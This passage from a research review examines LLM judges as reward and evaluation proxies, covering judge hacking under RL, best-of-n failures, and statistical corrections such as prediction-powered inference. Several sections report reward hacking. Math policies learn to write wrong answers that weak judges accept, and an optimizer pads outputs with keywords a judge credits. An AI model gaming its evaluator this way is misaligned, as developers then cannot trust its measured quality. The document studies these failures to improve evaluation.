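Searching through more answers makes a shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that if the panel's average error has variance v and no unusually heavy tails, the top-scoring of K candidates is overrated by at most √(2v·log K) on average, not counting any constant offset. With v = 0.25, this limit is 0.83 for 4 candidates and 1.86 for 1,000.

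Wang and colleagues also tested using the gold evaluator during training. They checked a random share of answers, replacing the proxy's score with the gold score and penalizing answers that the proxy had greatly overrated. Because the gold score was then no longer a neutral measure, they evaluated the results with the two Gemma judges. The policy's win rate against its starting point was 66.6% with no checks and 71.4% when they checked one answer in five, but rare checks with heavy penalties hardly helped.

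### An answer key as the gold standard

Mathematics problems allow a cleaner experiment because an answer key doesn't have a language model's biases. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) attaches a hidden answer check to every question and keeps it out of the judge's prompt and the training signal. It then tracks judge bias, the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Before training, it estimates the risk as the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts, since the model can learn to produce more of these answers.

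Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw no reference answer. These are five of the twelve combinations, before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Policy | Accepted by the judge | Correct by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
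| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

In the third row, the judge bias grew from 24 points to 66. By the end, nearly every answer under the weakest judge was wrong, and the judge accepted all of them. The stronger judges did better, but even the 7B judge gave higher marks to answers that were no more accurate. In one answer it accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

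To test whether these policies were too small to improve, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress was due to the judge. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the answer key, but it didn't get worse either, so the weak judges caused its earlier losses.

None of the twelve combinations shows the early improvement and later decline that Gao and colleagues found. Gao's proxies were good enough for the policy to improve at first. Wang's judges already accepted many wrong answers before training, and the policies mostly learned to write more answers of this kind.

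### Choosing the best of four answers

A judge can also fail at the mildest form of optimization, picking one answer from a few. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough to use. But choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

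The correlation is misleading because most of it comes from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and GPT-5 scores all of those answers low, as it should. That raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and only 26% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 19% of the variation in the reference scores lay within prompts. The contribution to the overall correlation is therefore:

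0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 reflects the ability that best-of-n sampling needs. GPT-5 also gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in about two thirds of comparisons, so the choice between them was random.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly removed most of these ties. With two answers to choose from, it raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and all six comparisons between them, where GPT-5 achieved 69% by comparing pairs and 80% by scoring answers separately. That test had only 40 prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between this 80% and the 21% in the main experiment, so the 21% may depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

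Four of the five other judges that Landesberg tried achieved between 19% and 48% of the possible improvement, and GPT-5.2 achieved 69%. GPT-5.2 may be the best judge, but some of its lead could come from family preference if a model from its family supplied the reference scores. Landesberg took those scores as given from an earlier project, apparently the one in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where a reference label cost 16 times as much as a judge's score. That price is more plausible for a larger model than for a human rater.

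The difference between the two correlations also matters for gold judges. A gold judge may agree well with people across varied prompts but still be poor at ranking answers to the same prompt, and training rewards depend on that ranking.

### Which gold judges people have checked

Human checks of a judge are most useful when they cover outputs from the models in training, because optimization has changed those outputs. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three of the study's researchers rated how harmful 150 responses were, without knowing which of 11 models had written them or at what stage of training. The judge's agreement with the researchers was 0.786 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.807. The sample deliberately covered a wide range of harm, which makes high agreement easier to reach, and the raters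 were not independent of the study.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the members of their panel with human graders in medicine and science. The gold standards in the other studies have had less direct checks:

| Study | Gold standard | Check against people |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model, 6B | None on the optimized answers; its labels count as true by definition |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | The researchers read 100 outputs and found that they misled the judge |
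| Raychev and colleagues | Fine-tuned Qwen3 32B | 79% agreement with Reddit votes on human stories, none on the policies' stories |
| Wang and colleagues | Two reward models, 8B | Compared with other models: 85–87% agreement |
| Landesberg | Stored reference scores | Taken as given |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Macro-F1 of 0.79–0.81, similar to agreement between human graders |
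| *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* | Model judge | Alpha of 0.786, against 0.807 between people |

Raychev and colleagues' respectable 79% comes from pairs of human-written stories on the same prompt, so it doesn't measure how well the gold judge rates a policy whose stories nearly all open with the same line.

A check on a small sample can also be too optimistic, especially if the developers used that sample to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched human labels exactly 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it. On the full set of 54 code repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time. In the same project, because the judge gave credit for certain keywords, an automatic optimizer rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them.

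A decline or plateau in a human-checked gold judge's scores is good evidence against the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with gpt-oss-120b. At intervals they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted how many of them all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. Results on HealthBench, a separate test, agreed. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other was still improving at the end. A change in the panel's errors could explain this pattern only if it penalized one policy and not the other.

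A rise in the gold judge's score is harder to interpret, even when people have checked that judge. With the stronger training judge, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the training judge's, but strong judges that compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded an answer for including things, so a longer answer with more claims could meet more criteria and still be worse. The human graders had checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria, not the rubrics themselves.

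## How far a few human labels can correct a judge

When researchers check a gold judge against people, they usually report how often the two agree. This agreement rate reflects the judge's errors but doesn't correct its scores. A developer can also use the same human labels to estimate how far the judge's average is off, and in which direction, and then subtract the error. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It works with any judge, however biased, but it often saves few labels compared with using human labels alone.

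### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are correct. The judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 82% of them. People then mark a random sample of 200 other answers, and the judge marks the same 200. People accept 154 of these (77%) and the judge accepts 168 (84%), so the judge's bias in this sample is 7 percentage points. Subtracting that bias from 82% gives an estimate of 75% correct.

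For N answers that only the judge has marked and n answers that people have marked too, the estimator is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − gⱼ)

Here g is the judge's verdict on an answer and h is the human verdict, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The judge's bias appears in the two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels on average. A single estimate can still be off, because 200 answers measure the bias only roughly. If the judge and the people disagreed on 26 of the 200, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 5.0 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.8 points, so the judge's 10,000 extra verdicts reduce it by less than a point.

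A refinement gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = h̄ + λ(ḡ_N − ḡ_n)

Here h̄ is the human average in the labelled sample, and ḡ_N and ḡ_n are the judge's averages on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier estimator (77 + 82 − 84 = 75), and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ in this example is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 75.6% with a margin of 4.7 points. With the best λ, the result is never less precise than the human labels alone, although a small sample may give a poor estimate of that λ.

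The correction assumes that the judge errs in the same way on the labelled sample as it does elsewhere. A developer who asks people to label only the answers on which the judge was uncertain would therefore measure its bias on those answers rather than its overall bias. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises drawing the sample at random, with at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. The developer should also tune the judge's prompt on separate answers, since a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look less biased there than it is on other answers.

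### What a high agreement rate leaves open

It is tempting to skip the correction when a judge agrees with people most of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how little the agreement rate guarantees. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are correct, p the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q the chance that it rejects a wrong one. Then:

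judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. At an agreement rate of r, the two terms sum to 1 − r, but the split between them is unknown. If all the errors are of one kind, the judge's score is too high or too low by 1 − r. At 85% agreement, the rate usually quoted for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a judge could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only models more than 30 points apart are certain to be ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their order would take an agreement rate above 99% for each.

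That is a worst case, and a judge generous to one model will often be generous to the next. But the ranking can also go wrong in an ordinary case. For example, a judge might answer 100 yes-or-no questions, get 80 right, and mark other models by whether they gave the same answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A model loses a mark whenever it is right on one of the 20 questions the judge got wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that on yes-or-no tasks such a judge reverses the order of all models that are strictly better than it, meaning that they are right wherever it is right.

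Real models are seldom strictly better than one another, and judges scramble their rankings more than they reverse them. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU's questions correctly, supplied the answer key for ten leading models of mid-2024, their order changed greatly. A simulated judge that was right 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random kept the order almost intact. The direction of a judge's errors can therefore affect a ranking more than their number.

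High agreement can make a false finding more likely. Arawjo simulated studies in which a biased judge scores groups of equal quality, and counted how often a standard significance test reported a difference. For most measures of agreement on five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and fell to the intended 5% only above 0.99. This is probably because less random error in the scores makes the judge's bias easier for the test to detect.

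A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's simulations, a developer changes a model's instructions to make it write more plainly, which improves its answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortens them. The judge favours long answers, so its scores for the two versions differ by only 0.08 points. Its agreement with human ratings is 0.83, which would reassure most developers. After a correction based on 15 human-labelled answers for each version, the estimated improvement is 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

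### The factor-of-two limit

To see how many human labels a judge can save, suppose a model's accuracy is 0.9, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and rejects 45% of its wrong ones. This judge is good by the usual measures. Its agreement rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, and it accepts 91% of all answers, so its bias is only one point.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If a is the share of answers that the judge accepts:

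ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (a(1 − a)) = 0.09 × 0.16 / 0.0819 ≈ 0.18

With the best weight, λ ≈ 0.44, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, or about 1.21 here. A developer with 1,000 human labels therefore gets at most the precision of about 1,210, even if the judge marks a million answers. Subtracting the full bias (λ = 1) would give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge, because the gap between the judge's verdict and the human's varies slightly more from answer to answer than the human verdict does.

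Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using pass-or-fail verdicts and a random sample of human labels can do better, unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the question. They also prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. In that case, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most 2,000 human labels alone.

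When a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and a judge agrees with people on 95, the judge at best catches all 5 wrong answers and also rejects 5 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and only people can tell which ones. This is roughly why the judge's help is limited. Here ρ² is 0.47, so each human label is worth about 1.9 labels used without the judge. If the model is strictly better than the judge on a yes-or-no task, so that the judge shares all of the model's mistakes, the judge accepts every wrong answer and a human label is worth at most 1.125.

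The agreement rate is a poor guide to these savings too. If the judge in the first example rejected 95% of wrong answers instead of 45%, its agreement rate would rise only from 90% to 95%, but 1,000 human labels would then be worth about 2,500. Most judges in the Singapore programming study were weak at catching wrong answers. A judge that accepted 90% of this model's answers at random would have no bias and would agree with people 82% of the time, but it would save no labels. The developer would still need them to find out that the judge's average happened to be right.

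Dorner and colleagues tested the twofold limit on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they graded models against each judge's own multiple-choice answers, so judging was exactly as hard as solving the questions. The value of a label stayed below two, and often far below, except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts raised the value close to two for some models but never above it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the value stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

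Two variations helped a little. The first had Llama 3.1 405B give a probability for each answer instead of a yes or no. This raised the savings factor, which passed two for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. The second treated MMLU's 57 subjects separately, which could help because a judge may be stronger than the model in some of them. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject.

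The limit doesn't apply when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model, either because the model is weak or because judging the task is easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most that each human label can be worth rises from two labels to four. This helps a developer who uses a frontier model to check the training of a small one. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the judge correctly grades about 95% of both its right and wrong answers, each human label is worth about five used without the judge. But optimization can destroy this advantage. In Wang's mathematics experiment, the weakest judges ended up accepting every answer, so their verdicts could no longer save any labels.

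The theorem covers any cheap grader, including crowdworkers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model being evaluated, using it can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

For planning, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least about 0.4, which makes each human label worth roughly 1.5 labels without the judge, and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. In the simulations with pass-or-fail verdicts, these thresholds corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge in the example, with 90% agreement, falls below the lower threshold. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a framework for calculating how many human labels a study needs alongside a judge's ratings. It keeps expert ratings as the standard where the verdict involves values, as in safety assessment and mental health.

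### Why comparing two models is harder

A judge's estimate of the gap between two models is off by the difference between its biases towards them, and this error may be larger than the true gap.

Measuring the bias separately for each model takes a fresh set of human labels every time, so developers have a reason to look for a correction they can reuse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts one from epidemiology, where it adjusts disease rates for an imperfect test:

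estimate = (a + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

If p and q don't depend on which model's answers the judge marks, a developer can measure them once and apply them to every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when they do depend on the model. The denominator, J = p + q − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. With shared values of p and q, the estimated gap between two models is the judge's raw gap divided by J. For any useful but imperfect judge, J lies between 0 and 1, so the shared correction widens the raw gap but can't change which model is ahead.

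Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Shared correction | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

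In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction evidently used Qwen's value, since dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. This correction put the weaker model far ahead, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, so a developer would have had no reason to doubt the result.

In mathematics the two values of J were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference could have been due to chance. A developer might therefore have decided to use the same correction for both models, but would still have found a significant lead for Qwen even though the models were practically level.

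In biology, prediction-powered inference identified the correct leader but overestimated its lead, and across both of Fiedler's judges, three of the method's four intervals missed the true value. The method is unbiased on average, so the most likely cause is an unrepresentative set of labelled answers. With such a weak judge, the best weight on its verdicts is small, so the estimate mostly repeats the gap in the labelled answers. Fiedler recommends reporting p, q and J for each model, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. This is sound advice, but it requires labels for every model and so loses much of the labelling saved by a shared correction.

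Comparing the models on the same questions usually gives a more precise result. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* Using different source texts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. The correction mattered even more. Intervals built only from the scores of GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With the correction, coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

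When both systems answer the same questions, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. The saving therefore depends on how well the judge tells apart answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's best-of-four study, GPT-5's correlation within prompts was 0.27, which would save about 7% of the reference labels in a paired comparison.

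These margins matter when a developer uses a frontier judge to detect when a reward model fails. If the frontier judge's average falls from 0.60 to 0.55 during training, the developer can use human labels at both checkpoints to check whether the fall is real or due to a change in the judge's bias. With 200 labels at each checkpoint and the judge from the first example, the margin on the difference is about 6.6 points, which is too wide to confirm a fall of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 labels at each checkpoint, or fewer if both versions of the model answer the same prompts.

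### What comparisons alone can't reveal

Could a developer avoid human labels by estimating the bias from the judge's own verdicts? A common approach fits a model of how the judge compares answers X and Y:

P(X wins) = σ(θ_X − θ_Y + c(v_X − v_Y) + κ)

Each answer has a quality θ and a presentation feature v, for example 1 if it is wordy and 0 if it is terse. The judge gives a bonus of c for wordiness and κ for the answer that comes first. σ turns the sum into a probability, as in AlpacaEval's length adjustment. After fitting c, the developer removes the wordiness bonus and ranks the answers by θ.

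Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the verdicts can't determine c. Add any number δ to the quality of every wordy answer and subtract δ from the bonus:

(θ + δv) + (c − δ)v = θ + cv

If longer answers win more often, they may be better, or the judge may favor longer answers. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, and no comparison can separate them because each answer has only one length. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data contained no information about c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Only the order effect κ can be measured, because the same two answers can be shown in either order. Afrin and Shihab's algebra for judges that share an error leads to the same difficulty.

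The fitting procedure still returns a value for c because it starts by assuming that quality and wordiness are unrelated. The correction worked well when Xu and colleagues built answers for which this was true. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it raised recovery of the five best answers out of 30 from 50% to 82%. On SummEval's summaries, where people rated longer summaries higher, the same correction lowered recovery from 52% to 43%. The exact proof doesn't apply to AlpacaEval's adjustment, because each model's answers vary in length from question to question, but the adjustment needs a similar assumption, that a model's longer answers aren't better than its shorter ones.

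Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw scores do. With 10 or more such labels, this rule never applied the correction where wordiness was a sign of quality, but the test used only 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also cautious, and with 40 labels it applied the correction in only 59% of the cases where wordiness was irrelevant. Xu and colleagues also allow a strong judge to supply the trusted labels, which saves money but brings back the problem if that judge favors wordy answers too.

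The other way to measure c is to write the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and have the judge compare the two. Both versions have the same quality, so the verdicts measure c directly. Soumik's test of verbosity used similar pairs. The method needs no human labels, but someone still has to decide whether the elaboration is empty.

### Tests that stay valid with an imperfect judge

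Sometimes a developer needs only a yes or a no, for example on whether a model gives unsafe answers less than 10% of the time. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. People label a small sample, which shows what share of unsafe answers the judge flags (t) and what share of safe answers it flags by mistake (f). For a safety limit α, the test works out how many flags to expect from a model exactly at the limit:

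expected share flagged = tα + f(1 − α)

The model passes if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than that. The gap must be larger when the human sample is small, because t and f are then less certain. This keeps the chance of passing an unsafe model near the chosen level, usually 5%.

The drawback is that safe models may fail. Suppose people label 200 answers and find 10 unsafe. The judge flags 8 of those 10 and also 10 of the 190 safe ones, so it agrees with people on 94% of the answers. At those rates, it would flag 12.7% of the answers from a model at the limit of 10% unsafe answers. If the judge then marks 10,000 more answers, Feng and colleagues' formula passes the model only if the judge flags at most 9.5% of them, which corresponds to a true unsafe rate of about 5.7%. A comparable test on the 200 human labels alone would pass a model at about 6.5%, so using this judge makes the test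 slightly stricter than necessary. If the developer knew exactly what shares of unsafe and safe answers the judge flags (t and f), a model could pass at about 9.3%.

Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate t and f the oracle gap. They derive the exact condition under which their test beats human labels alone, and the judge in this example does not meet it. In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually passed more of the safe models. They still prefer their own test because it reports the judge's two error rates, which helps a developer choose a judge.

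Some of the same researchers tried to narrow the gap in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a plausible range. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, and by up to about 30% when it also treated the judge's confident and doubtful verdicts separately. The improvement was largest when there were few human labels. The improvement is modest because the plausible range comes from the same human labels as the method's other estimates.

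Getting the judge's error rates from an outside source could save far more human labels. Take again the model with an accuracy of 0.9 and the judge that agrees with people on 90% of the model's answers, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 further verdicts. If the developer has to estimate the judge's error rates from those labels, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,190 without a judge. If the developer already knows the rates, Shen and colleagues' formula makes them equivalent to about 2,760, and that number keeps growing as the judge adds verdicts. Dorner and colleagues' limit doesn't apply here, because it assumes that nobody knows the error rates in advance.

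But a wrong assumption about the rates leaves a bias that more data can't remove. If the developer assumes that the judge rejects 7% of correct answers when it really rejects 5%, the estimated accuracy settles at about 92.5% instead of 90%. An estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone would typically be off by about one point. A developer who reuses the rates from an earlier model takes this risk, since the same judge had very different rates on Fiedler's two models.
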